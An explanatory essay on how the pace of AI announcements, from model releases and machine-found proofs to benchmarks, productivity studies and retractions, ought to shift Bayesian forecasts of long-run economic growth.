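# How the pace of AI research announcements shapes beliefs about long-run economic change

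## The kinds of AI announcement, and what economic growth measures

Economic growth is the rise in what an economy produces. In rich countries it runs at about 2% a year, and forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will change that rate differ enormously. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years with forecasts of world output growing by more than 30% a year. People at both ends of that range see the same news. AI companies and researchers announce new models, solved problems, test scores and productivity studies almost every week, and later correct some of them. How far this news should move a long-run forecast depends partly on what each announcement establishes and partly on what the growth statistics measure.

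AI announcements came in quick succession in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). In the same week the company released a new public model, GPT-6 Astra, and *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026) lists further mathematical results that came with it. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, by the count in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Anthropic released two updated models on 9 November. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous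 problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that Alpöge and a colleague announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's on the same day, and that hardly anyone had attention left for it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already titled a post about an earlier batch of results *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*.

### Five kinds of announcement

Most AI announcements are about a model release, a solved research problem, a benchmark score, a productivity study, or a correction to one of these. They differ in who issues them, how outsiders can check them, and how much the issuer actually claims.

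A company makes a *model release* when it opens a new system to customers. It asserts that the system is available at a stated price and works better than the last one. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, described the November release as offering superior performance at a price 20% below that of GPT-6 Astra. Customers can check the price at once and try the model on their own work, though "better" will mean different things to a programmer and a tax adviser. A release matters for the economy in a way that a research result does not, because it gives people a tool they can use. The laboratories' strongest systems may not be on sale. OpenAI described the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" when nobody outside the company could buy it.

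A laboratory, or a researcher who worked with a model, announces a *solved research problem* by claiming both that the result is correct and that an AI system produced it. OpenAI separated these claims in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* by crediting the mathematical arguments to its system and taking responsibility for their correctness itself. The announcement is a milestone when AI had not reached such a result before.

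The traditional check on a proof is a slow reading by specialists. In February 2026, when OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, has made part of that reading unnecessary. Alpöge published no ordinary paper on the Riemann hypothesis, only 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) they set out four things that had to hold:

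- Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Independent checking programs accept the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled and that two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. But a computer cannot tell whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, and Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, pointed out on the day of the release that experts would still have to check exactly what the code proved. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean certificates for 42% of OpenAI's October results, which leaves more than half for human readers to check.

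A *benchmark score* is usually the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. Developers publish scores for their own models, and universities and testing firms publish others. Each score applies only to a particular model, with particular settings, on those tasks. Outsiders can rerun the test, and they sometimes get a lower score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University, documents this and several other weaknesses. The test questions may have been in a model's training data, which inflates its score (researchers call this contamination). The questions may also be faulty. One review put the share of invalid questions at 2% for one widely used mathematics test and 42% for another. Once the leading models all score near the top, a benchmark is saturated and can no longer distinguish between them.

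*Productivity studies* come from economists at universities, central banks and companies. Some measure what has already happened. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper by US Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and think the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. The Federal Reserve labels such papers preliminary, and most of the analysis dates from June 2026, before the autumn's results. Other economists can check such a study by examining its data and repeating it on newer figures. A forecast is harder to check because its outcome lies years ahead, and until then critics can only question its inputs. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, two influential 2024 papers, one by Acemoglu and one by Philippe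 Aghion and Simon Bunel, reached very different conclusions by putting different assumptions into the same formula.

A *correction* is any later change to an announced result, from a revised score to a full withdrawal, called a retraction. It may come from the original issuer or from a critic. OpenAI published its October papers in a public repository and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had set up protocols for revising them. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, a rate that Leech and colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at this level. Withdrawing a proof makes the problem open again, but it doesn't show that the statement is false or that AI cannot prove it.

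### Output and productivity

Real gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Only final goods are included, to avoid double counting. For example, the price of a loaf of bread already covers the cost of the baker's flour, so the flour isn't counted separately. Dividing real GDP by the population gives real GDP per person, the usual measure of how rich a country is.

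GDP can rise without anyone becoming more productive, for example when people work more hours, or when firms and households spend more and put idle capacity to use. AI has already raised GDP through extra spending. Using the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy, Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that the boom in data-centre construction has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The effect is small because most of the investment goes on imports, which do not add to US output. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the estimate to about 0.6%. These estimates exclude any productivity gains from using AI.

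Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It relates to GDP per person through a simple identity:

GDP per person = output per hour × hours worked per person

If AI raised output per hour by 10% while people worked 10% fewer hours, GDP per person would fall slightly, by 1%.

Output per hour can itself rise for two reasons. Workers may have more equipment, or they and their equipment may achieve more than before. Economists separate the two with a production function, of which the most common form is

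Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is hours worked and α is capital's share of income, often about one third. The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP): the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. In terms of growth rates this becomes

growth of output per hour = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital per hour

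Suppose investment in data centres raises capital per hour by 3% in a year. With α at one third, labour productivity rises by 1% even if TFP does not change. A jump in labour productivity during an investment boom may therefore reflect little more than the quantity of new machines. TFP is closer to what people usually mean by technical progress, but statisticians can't observe it directly. They calculate it as a remainder, so it includes any errors in the other terms.

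### Levels and growth rates

A level effect is a one-off rise in output, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows. In an economy growing by 2% a year, a one-off 10% productivity gain from AI, spread over a decade, would raise growth to about 3% for those ten years. Growth would then return to 2%, with output 10% higher than it would otherwise have been. If AI instead raised the growth rate to 3% for good, the statistics would look almost identical for the first decade, but after thirty years output would be about 34% higher than without AI, and the gap would keep widening.

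Disagreements about AI often mix changes in the level of GDP with yearly growth rates. Acemoglu's figure of less than 2% is a rise in the level of GDP over ten years, which comes to about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. The 30% in the most optimistic forecasts is a yearly rate, and ten years of it would make an economy nearly fourteen times as large. Comparing 2% with 30% directly therefore greatly understates the gap between the two views.

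The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas recommend starting from levels for this reason. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, would have a forecaster ask first how much richer people will be in, say, fifteen years, and only then work out the growth rate. If output is to be M times its present level after T years, the yearly rate g is

g = M^(1/T) − 1

An economy must grow 4.7% a year (2^(1/15) − 1) to become twice as rich in fifteen years, and 16.6% a year (10^(1/15) − 1) to become ten times as rich.

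| Yearly growth | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 |

Moll and Imas suspect that most people would name much lower growth rates if they approached the question this way. That is a guess about psychology, and they are not neutral, since they think growth of 10% or more is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. The arithmetic doesn't depend on their view, though. A tenfold rise by the early 2040s requires double-digit annual growth, and growth of 16.6% a year produces a hundredfold rise in thirty years.

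Growth is also unlikely to jump overnight, and if it starts slowly, it must be faster later for the economy to reach the same size. If the economy grows by 2% a year for the first five of the fifteen years, it needs to grow by about 6.1% a year over the remaining ten to double, and by nearly 25% a year to reach ten times its present size.

### From an announcement to a growth figure

For an announced AI advance to show up in growth statistics, four things must be true: the capability is real, it leads to useful work, that work raises economic growth, and the published figures capture the growth. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. Suppose a reader gives each of the last three a 50% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. Even if a milestone proves that the capability is real, the chance that all four are true is still only one in eight.

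*Announcement to capability.* An announced result may or may not reflect an ability that the system has and can use again. A solved problem can be very strong evidence that it does. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted AI solutions to the great open problems of mathematics as a sign that the wildest predictions about AI deserved attention. But a correct theorem does not show how much help the system had or how often it fails. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related questions with Alpöge, asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned of from them. OpenAI said that it had not looked at their data, but that it could not entirely rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve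 its models. The Navier–Stokes effort took roughly 10,000 AI agents and cost millions of dollars. Leech and colleagues estimate that the October results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. Those results came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had put to the model.

*Capability to useful work.* An ability is economically useful when it does something people would pay for and does it dependably under ordinary working conditions. Stanford HAI cautions that even a valid high benchmark score does not always carry over to practice. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October mathematics, but has no doubt that some will follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas. Both remarks seem right, and they leave open how long after the announcement the economic benefit will come.

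*Useful work to growth.* Work that AI does well in some firms raises national output noticeably only if it spreads to many others, which economists call diffusion, and if production is not limited by the tasks AI cannot do. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing fast but that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in capabilities is already under way but deny that it will soon bring double-digit growth. Their position makes sense only if the link from useful work to growth is separate from the earlier ones.

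Statisticians have to detect any growth from AI and separate it from everything else that moves GDP. Furman believes that AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but concedes that the signs are debatable. Moll and Imas add that GDP may miss part of what people gain from AI. GDP can also overstate the gains. Data-centre construction has added 0.3% to US GDP, and that spending would count even if the finished data centres never did any useful work.

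## How much an announcement, or a run of them, should change a forecast

A forecaster who learns that AI has reached a milestone can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to decide how far to change her forecast of economic growth. She needs to estimate how probable the news was if growth is going to speed up, and how probable it was if growth is not. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, the news should hardly change her forecast, however impressive it is.

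### A single announcement

In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if the event will happen, divided by the probability of that news if it won't.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to growth passing 5% a year by 2035. An AI company is working on a famous open problem, and she expects a proof within the year with probability 0.9 if that growth is coming and 0.7 if it is not. (These numbers are invented and are used throughout.) The proof arrives. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, so her odds go from 1:9 to 1:7. Her forecast rises by only 2.5 percentage points, to 12.5%, even though the result may be in the newspapers for a week.

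If the year ends without a proof, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.3, or one third, and her forecast drops to about 3.6%. The drop is larger than the rise because she thought a proof likely in either case, so its absence would surprise her more. Before the year begins, she puts the chance of a proof at 72% (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7). Her average forecast at the end of the year is then 0.72 × 12.5% + 0.28 × 3.6%, or 10%, the same as her starting forecast. This equality holds for any evidence and any numbers, so someone who expects next year's news to raise her forecast should raise it today.

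The ratio of 1.29 is low because a proof bears directly only on whether AI has a capability, and growth depends on several further steps. Suppose the forecaster thinks AI has a 93% chance of being highly capable if fast growth is coming and a 67% chance if it is not, and that a highly capable AI has a 95% chance of finding the proof and a less capable one 20%. Together these estimates produce the original 0.9 and 0.7. The proof is then strong evidence of capability, with a likelihood ratio of 4.75, and should raise her confidence that AI is highly capable from 69% to 91%. Her growth forecast, however, rises only to 12.5%. Even a proof that removed all doubt about capability would raise the forecast to no more than 13.5%, because she doesn't expect fast growth in most of the futures in which AI is that capable.

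Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about the 0.7. Moll and Imas, who accept that capabilities are exploding and still expect growth to stay far below 10%, should put it close to 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and another solved problem should barely change their growth forecast. Someone who thinks that an AI able to settle the great open problems will soon be able to do most other work would choose a much lower number. At 0.3, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the forecast rises from 10% to 25%. Both sides can agree that a proof is correct and important and still reasonably change their forecasts by different amounts.

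People who agree on the likelihood ratio may still have very different forecasts. A ratio of 1.29 moves a forecast of 1% to 1.3%, and a forecast of 30% to 35.5%. Only evidence with a much higher or lower ratio can bring their forecasts close together.

### News that people already expected

An event that was certain in either case has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast. Few events are that certain, but people often learn most of an announcement's content beforehand. If the forecaster hears a reliable rumour of the proof and becomes 95% sure that it exists, she should move from 10% to about 12.1%. The official announcement would then add only 0.4 points, whereas a denial would lower her forecast to 3.6%.

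The date on a press release is often a poor guide to when the people who follow AI most closely learned the news. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that outside experts have used several new models before their release. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week early, and the British and American AI safety institutes tested the company's o1 model in advance.

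An announcement that falls short of what people expected should lower a forecast. Andrews and Farboodi compared 30 dates on which leading laboratories released major models with forecasts on Metaculus, a website where members of the public predict future events. The median forecast for the arrival of a form of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Other things happened in those weeks too, so the models may not have caused every shift. Each new model was better than the last, but people had already expected some improvement, so a release was good news only if the model improved more than they expected.

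### A run of announcements

When pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten independent announcements, each with a ratio of about 1.29, have a combined ratio of about 12.3, which raises a 10% forecast to 58%. A forecaster who dismissed each one as too weak to matter would wrongly stay at 10%.

Independence is a demanding condition, though. It requires that the first announcement make the second no more or less likely for someone who already knew whether fast growth was coming. Ten reports of the same proof fail this condition, and so do ten different proofs by the same model, since whatever enabled it to find the first also helped it find the others. If all ten reflect one underlying advance and were certain to follow from it, they count as one piece of evidence and the forecast stays at 12.5%.

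Between these extremes is the case of ten different milestones that all test the same capability. Each makes the forecaster more confident that the capability is real, but under the split used above, her growth forecast can't rise above 13.5% even if she is certain of it. Her forecast is very close to that limit after three milestones.

| Number of announcements | Growth forecast if all are independent | If all test one capability | If all reflect one advance |
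|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 28% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 58% | 13.5% | 12.5% |

To get close to 58%, the forecaster would also need news about the other steps, for instance that firms are using AI on a large scale or that output per hour is rising in the industries that use it most. A survey of firms may justify a bigger change in her forecast than an eleventh theorem, even if it gets far less attention.

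### What the counts measure

By almost any count, AI news is arriving faster than it did a few years ago. Andrews and Farboodi list the major releases of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and find six release dates in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025. This rise doesn't necessarily mean that progress has more than doubled in speed, because the count depends partly on how companies divide up and name their products. OpenAI accounted for six of the sixteen releases in 2025, including GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. If we count only models that started a new whole-numbered version, there were about six in 2023 and about seven in 2025.

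Neither count measures how much better the models became. If a laboratory splits one advance into two equal releases, the number of announcements doubles but the evidence stays the same, because two likelihood ratios of about 1.13 multiply to the original 1.29. More frequent releases are evidence of faster progress only if the average improvement per release has not shrunk in proportion, and checking that requires measuring the improvements.

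The number of research papers has also grown. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv, the server where scientists in many fields post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took about eight years to double, then doubled again in two. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools, which make some research tasks faster and easier, and reports that individual authors now submit more papers each month. This is a real effect of AI on work, but the number of discoveries may not have risen as fast as the number of papers.

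Some of the growth in AI papers comes from splitting the same work into more papers. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while submissions to arXiv as a whole roughly doubled. Among the new submissions, arXiv's staff identified "thin papers" of narrow scope and "salami papers", in which researchers split one study into several submissions. Five papers from one study are almost fully dependent on one another, so a reader who counts them as five separate findings will overstate the evidence.

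The papers have also become harder to judge at a glance. *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance*, from the research institute Data & Society, describes moderators who once skimmed ten to fifteen abstracts a day and now face fluent, well-referenced papers with no substance. Good writing used to be more common in good work than in bad, which gave it a likelihood ratio above 1. AI has made good writing easy to produce, so the ratio has dropped towards 1, and good writing now does little to help outsiders quickly identify serious research.

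On 1 October arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month. Submissions still rose, to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has limited authors to twenty papers each for 2027, or one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. If these limits eventually reduce submissions, the drop won't be evidence that research has slowed.

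OpenAI's release of 6 October, with papers on 372 open problems, is the most extreme case so far of many results from one source. Because the results came from the same system on the same day, it makes sense to treat the release as one large piece of evidence about what the model can do, and to give it one likelihood ratio. Counting them as 372 independent announcements, each with a ratio of 1.29, would absurdly make fast growth a practical certainty. The batch is still stronger evidence than any one of its proofs, because a single success might have been luck or an unusually suitable problem, and hundreds of successes rule that out.

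### Selection and rivalry

People hear about successes more often than failures. A laboratory that attempts ten problems and solves eight can announce only the eight. Suppose the attempts are independent and each has the probabilities used above. A forecaster who counts only the eight successes would raise her forecast from 10% to 45%. Each failure has a likelihood ratio of one third, so counting the two failures as well would lower her forecast to 8.4%, below where she began. She would expect about nine successes in a world heading for fast growth and about seven in one that was not, and eight fits the second slightly better.

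A laboratory may also work on many problems and announce whichever it solves. Suppose it has fifty targets, and its chance of solving each is 9% if fast growth is coming and 7% if it is not. Success on one target that the laboratory had named in advance would have the usual ratio of 1.29. But the chance of at least one success is about 99% if fast growth is coming and 97% if it is not. News that the laboratory has solved at least one of its targets therefore has a ratio of only 1.02, and raises the forecast from 10% to 10.2%.

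The forecaster needs to know the number of attempts. In the October results, the model solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, or about one in eleven. If a later model solved one in four of a comparable set, that would be clear evidence of progress, but a later batch of 1,000 solutions from an unknown number of attempts might only show that the company had spent more on computing.

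Rivalry affects the timing of announcements, and sometimes their subject. Axios reports that OpenAI began its work on the Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI then tried its new model on the remaining ones. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the rumoured success by Anthropic's models, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The announcement came a week later. Because one laboratory's result, or the rumour of it, helped prompt the other's, the cluster of results that September is weaker evidence about the underlying pace of research than it appears. Outsiders still learned from OpenAI's result that a second company had a system able to do such work at short notice.

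Model releases may cluster for the same reason. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude on the same day in March 2023. In 2025 Google and OpenAI released models on consecutive days in January, and xAI and Google did so in November. Andrews and Farboodi add a statistical test that remains valid if one laboratory's release prompts another to hurry. The dates alone are weak evidence of clustering, since sixteen releases spread at random over about 250 working days would produce roughly one pair on consecutive days, and 2025 had two.

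Competition between laboratories can lead them to announce results earlier without changing when they acquire the abilities behind those results. A quiet month may then follow a busy one, and a forecaster who raised her forecast during the busy month should not take the quiet one as proof that progress has stalled.

### How much a forecast should swing

A forecaster who keeps changing her mind may be reacting to noise, or she may be responding sensibly to a confusing run of evidence. It is hard to tell which without knowing how informative each piece of news was. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a test that uses only the forecasts.

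They measure movement by squaring each change in the forecast and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and it is zero when the forecaster is sure either way. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule from a sound starting point, the two are connected:

expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

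If a forecast changes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational forecaster's average future forecast equals her present one, so p − q averages zero, and the movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

The running example obeys the rule. The forecast begins at 10%, with an uncertainty of 0.09. It then moves by 2.5 points with probability 0.72, or by 6.4 points in the other direction with probability 0.28, which makes the expected movement 0.0016. Average uncertainty falls by exactly the same amount. (If the proof arrives, uncertainty actually rises, because 12.5% is closer to 50% than 10% is. The rule holds only on average over both outcomes.)

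By 2035 the forecaster will know whether growth passed 5%, so her uncertainty will be zero. Her expected movement over the whole period is therefore 0.09. A single jump from 10% to 40% would by itself produce that much movement. She may have good reason for such a jump, but a forecaster who regularly makes jumps of that size and then reverses them is almost certainly overreacting.

Suppose a forecast goes from 30% to 50%, back to 30%, and up to 50% again. Each change is 0.2, which squares to 0.04, so total movement is 0.12. Uncertainty has risen from 0.21 to 0.25. The forecaster has changed her mind three times and is less sure than when she started, which looks like a clear case of excessive swings.

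A rational forecaster could easily go from 30% to 50%, back to 30% and up to 50% again, so that path doesn't show that someone is irrational. Suppose that at 30% she is waiting for a result that has a 60% chance of raising her forecast to 50% and will otherwise rule out fast growth. At 50% she is waiting for a different result, which has a 5/7 chance of returning her to 30% and will otherwise confirm fast growth. Both sets of odds obey Bayes' rule, and the chance that she follows the whole path is 0.6 × 5/7 × 0.6, or about 26%. Augenblick and Rabin give a similar example, in which two politicians take turns at risking a gaffe that would lose the election. Each day without a gaffe moves the forecast back towards the politician who was at risk that day.

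Augenblick and Rabin derive an upper limit on movement in a single series of forecasts, measured as the sum of squared changes, that a rational forecaster will exceed at most 5% of the time. For a series that runs until the answer is known, the limit is 2.69 if the forecast starts at 50% and, by their formula, about 2.48 if it starts at 30%. A forecaster who starts at 30% would have to swing between 30% and 50% about 62 times to reach the limit. It is deliberately cautious, and they think the true limit for a 50% start is about half as high, but even that would take dozens of swings to reach.

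The test becomes useful when researchers pool many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports-betting exchange moved about as much as they should have, after Augenblick and Rabin removed very short-term fluctuations. People therefore do tend to revise their forecasts too much, though on this evidence the excess is fairly small.

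The test never counts a change from 50% as excessive, however unjustified, because the term 2p − 1 is zero at that starting point. In the path above, all of the apparent excess comes from the two steps that begin at 30%.

A more serious limitation for AI is that many forecasters give a date instead of a probability. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of expected values, some rational process makes that series likely. So a forecaster whose expected date for AGI (AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people) moves from 2032 to 2036 and back within a year need not be irrational. A four-year shift is large if the forecaster was sure of the date to within two years, but small if the range covered half a century. Readers therefore need to know how widely the forecaster's probability was spread, as well as the central date, to judge the shift. Forecasters who want others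 to be able to check their consistency would do better to publish the probability of a defined event by a fixed year.

### How people react to weak and strong news

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people overreact to AI announcements. The closest evidence comes from *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024), which compares people's reactions to evidence of different strengths with the reactions Bayes' rule prescribes.

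In their first experiment, 500 people recruited online saw two decks of cards, one green and one purple. One deck had more diamonds and the other had correspondingly more spades. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants stated the probability that it had picked each deck. The researchers varied the strength of the evidence by changing the mix of suits, so that the card pointed to the right deck anywhere from barely more than 50% to about 95% of the time. Earlier experiments of this type had not used single cards that were right less than 60% of the time, and had mostly concluded that people react too little to evidence.

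Participants overreacted to the weakest cards, treating the evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and underreacted to the strongest, treating it as about two-thirds as strong as it was. They switched from one to the other when a card was right 64% of the time. A second experiment, also with 500 people, set the starting probability at one quarter, one third or one half and found the same pattern.

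Augenblick and colleagues explain these errors as a reasonable response to uncertainty. People usually know which way a piece of news points but are unsure how strong it is. They make a rough estimate and, knowing it is rough, adjust it towards the strength of an ordinary piece of news. This makes weak news seem stronger than it is and strong news seem weaker. In line with this explanation, the errors were smaller among participants who had more practice at the task or did better on a short reasoning test.

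Card decks are artificial, so the third experiment used basketball. The researchers gave 500 American fans a series of situations from an imaginary professional game and asked for each team's chance of winning after a scored or missed shot. They took the correct answers from a calculator based on past games. Fans treated a basket early in the game, which is weak evidence of who will win, as about 1.6 times as informative as it was. They gave a basket in the last quarter, which is much stronger evidence, less than two-thirds of its proper weight.

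Markets with real money at stake behaved similarly. Implied probabilities moved too much long before the outcome and too little shortly before it, both in betting on about 260,000 sporting events and in about twenty years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. For the options, the switch from too much to too little movement came about two weeks before expiry.

A forecast of growth in 2035 resembles the early part of the game, because the outcome is years away and most single pieces of news carry little information about it. Augenblick and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that even a string of news is fairly weak evidence about the long run and that people will therefore tend to overreact to it. The card results also suggest that dividing an advance into small announcements could increase the reaction to it. If the evidence from the proof with a likelihood ratio of 1.29 arrived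 as ten small independent updates, a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule would still go from 10% to 12.5%. One who overreacted to each update as much as the participants in the first experiment did would reach about 16%.

Some findings point the other way. In a working-paper version of the study, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) report that people reacted less to three cards shown together than to one card of the same total strength. A batch of results released on one day might therefore get less of a reaction than the same results spread over a year. Piccione and Rubinstein argue in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that people underestimate how strongly two weak signs of a rare event support it when they occur together. If an event has a 1% chance, one sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises that chance to about 9%, and a second, independent sign of the same strength raises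 it to about 50%. Someone who notes only that each sign alone leaves the event unlikely will miss this. Fast growth is historically rare, so people who expect it could fairly say that sceptics are making this mistake, though their argument would depend on the signs being independent.

How much people react to news also depends on what they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave people the same information and asked them either to judge the underlying state or to forecast a future outcome. People reacted too little when judging the state and too much when forecasting. By analogy, people may react too little to a new AI result when asked how capable AI is now, and too much to the same result when asked to forecast GDP.

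The threshold for weak news also varies with the setting. Estimates from the card experiment imply that people would overreact to news with a ratio of 1.29, while those from the basketball experiment imply a slight underreaction. People seem to compare a piece of news with what they consider normal for its kind, and no one has measured what that is for AI. Augenblick and colleagues mention evidence that memorable extreme cases may raise this standard. If so, a year of famous theorems could make people read too much into routine model releases.

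We should expect people to react too little to rare, very strong evidence. News with a likelihood ratio of 20, about the strongest in the card experiments, should move a forecast from 10% to 69%. Someone who gave it two-thirds of its proper weight would move only to about 45%. Several years of national accounts showing output per hour growing at 5% might be about as strong as a ratio of 20 in favor of fast growth. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence about what AI can do in mathematics, but weaker evidence for fast growth than those accounts would be. If people react to real news as they did in the experiments, those who heard about the proof in November probably changed their view of AI's abilities too little and their view of future growth too much.

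## Corrections and retractions

Real announcements are less dependable than those in the running example, where every announced proof turned out to be real. Researchers may invent data or make a mistake in a proof, companies may misdescribe a sound result, and the people who write tests may get the answers wrong. A forecaster needs to know which of these happened before she responds to a correction, because they differ in how much of the original evidence remains valid.

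### False data

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He reported that a large company had introduced an AI tool for designing new materials among roughly a thousand of its scientists. He claimed that those who used it discovered 44% more materials and that the most productive tenth raised their output by 81%.

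Such a finding would matter more for growth forecasts than those of most productivity studies, because faster research could raise productivity in every industry. If the 44% increase held for all research and TFP growth rose in proportion, from 1% a year to 1.44%, output after ten years would be about 4.4% higher than otherwise. That is more than twice the total effect Acemoglu expects from AI over the same period.

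MIT disowned the paper on 16 May 2025. In a letter to arXiv, published in MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), the university's discipline committee wrote that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Student privacy law and MIT's own policy barred the university from publishing its review's findings, so outsiders still don't know whether any such experiment took place. Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote, said they were speaking out because the paper was already affecting projections of what AI would do for science, even though no journal had published it.

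Several institutions had relied on the paper by then. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, and the European Central Bank. The Research Service referred to the paper in a report of 27 March 2025 and the Bank did so on 1 April, both after MIT's confidential review in early February. The careers charity 80,000 Hours used the paper in its case for AGI by 2030, and dozens of academic papers cited it.

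The two public bodies mentioned the finding in general accounts of how AI is changing work and the economy, and no law or interest-rate decision appears to have depended on it. The best-known growth forecasts, Acemoglu's and the rival one by Aghion and Bunel, could not have used the paper because they date from the first half of 2024 and it appeared that November.

A forecaster who learns that the data were worthless should return to her forecast from before she read the paper. If the paper had moved her from 10% to 12.5%, she should go back to 10% and no lower, because MIT did not show that AI tools fail to help materials scientists. She should also undo any change she made because of articles and reports that repeated the finding, which is harder because she may not remember which ones repeated it.

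### A wrong result

In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematical manuscripts within 24 hours of posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The three retractions therefore amount to one mistake, just as several proofs by one model may amount to one success. The error was found quickly because anyone could read the proofs, whereas only Toner-Rodgers could examine his data.

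The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (three out of 722) is low partly because mathematicians can often repair a faulty proof without giving up the theorem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) covers eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. An AI checking system called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each preprint that OpenAI's own reviewers had missed, and outside experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions survived revision, but someone who heard only that all eleven papers contained errors would probably have concluded that the results were false.

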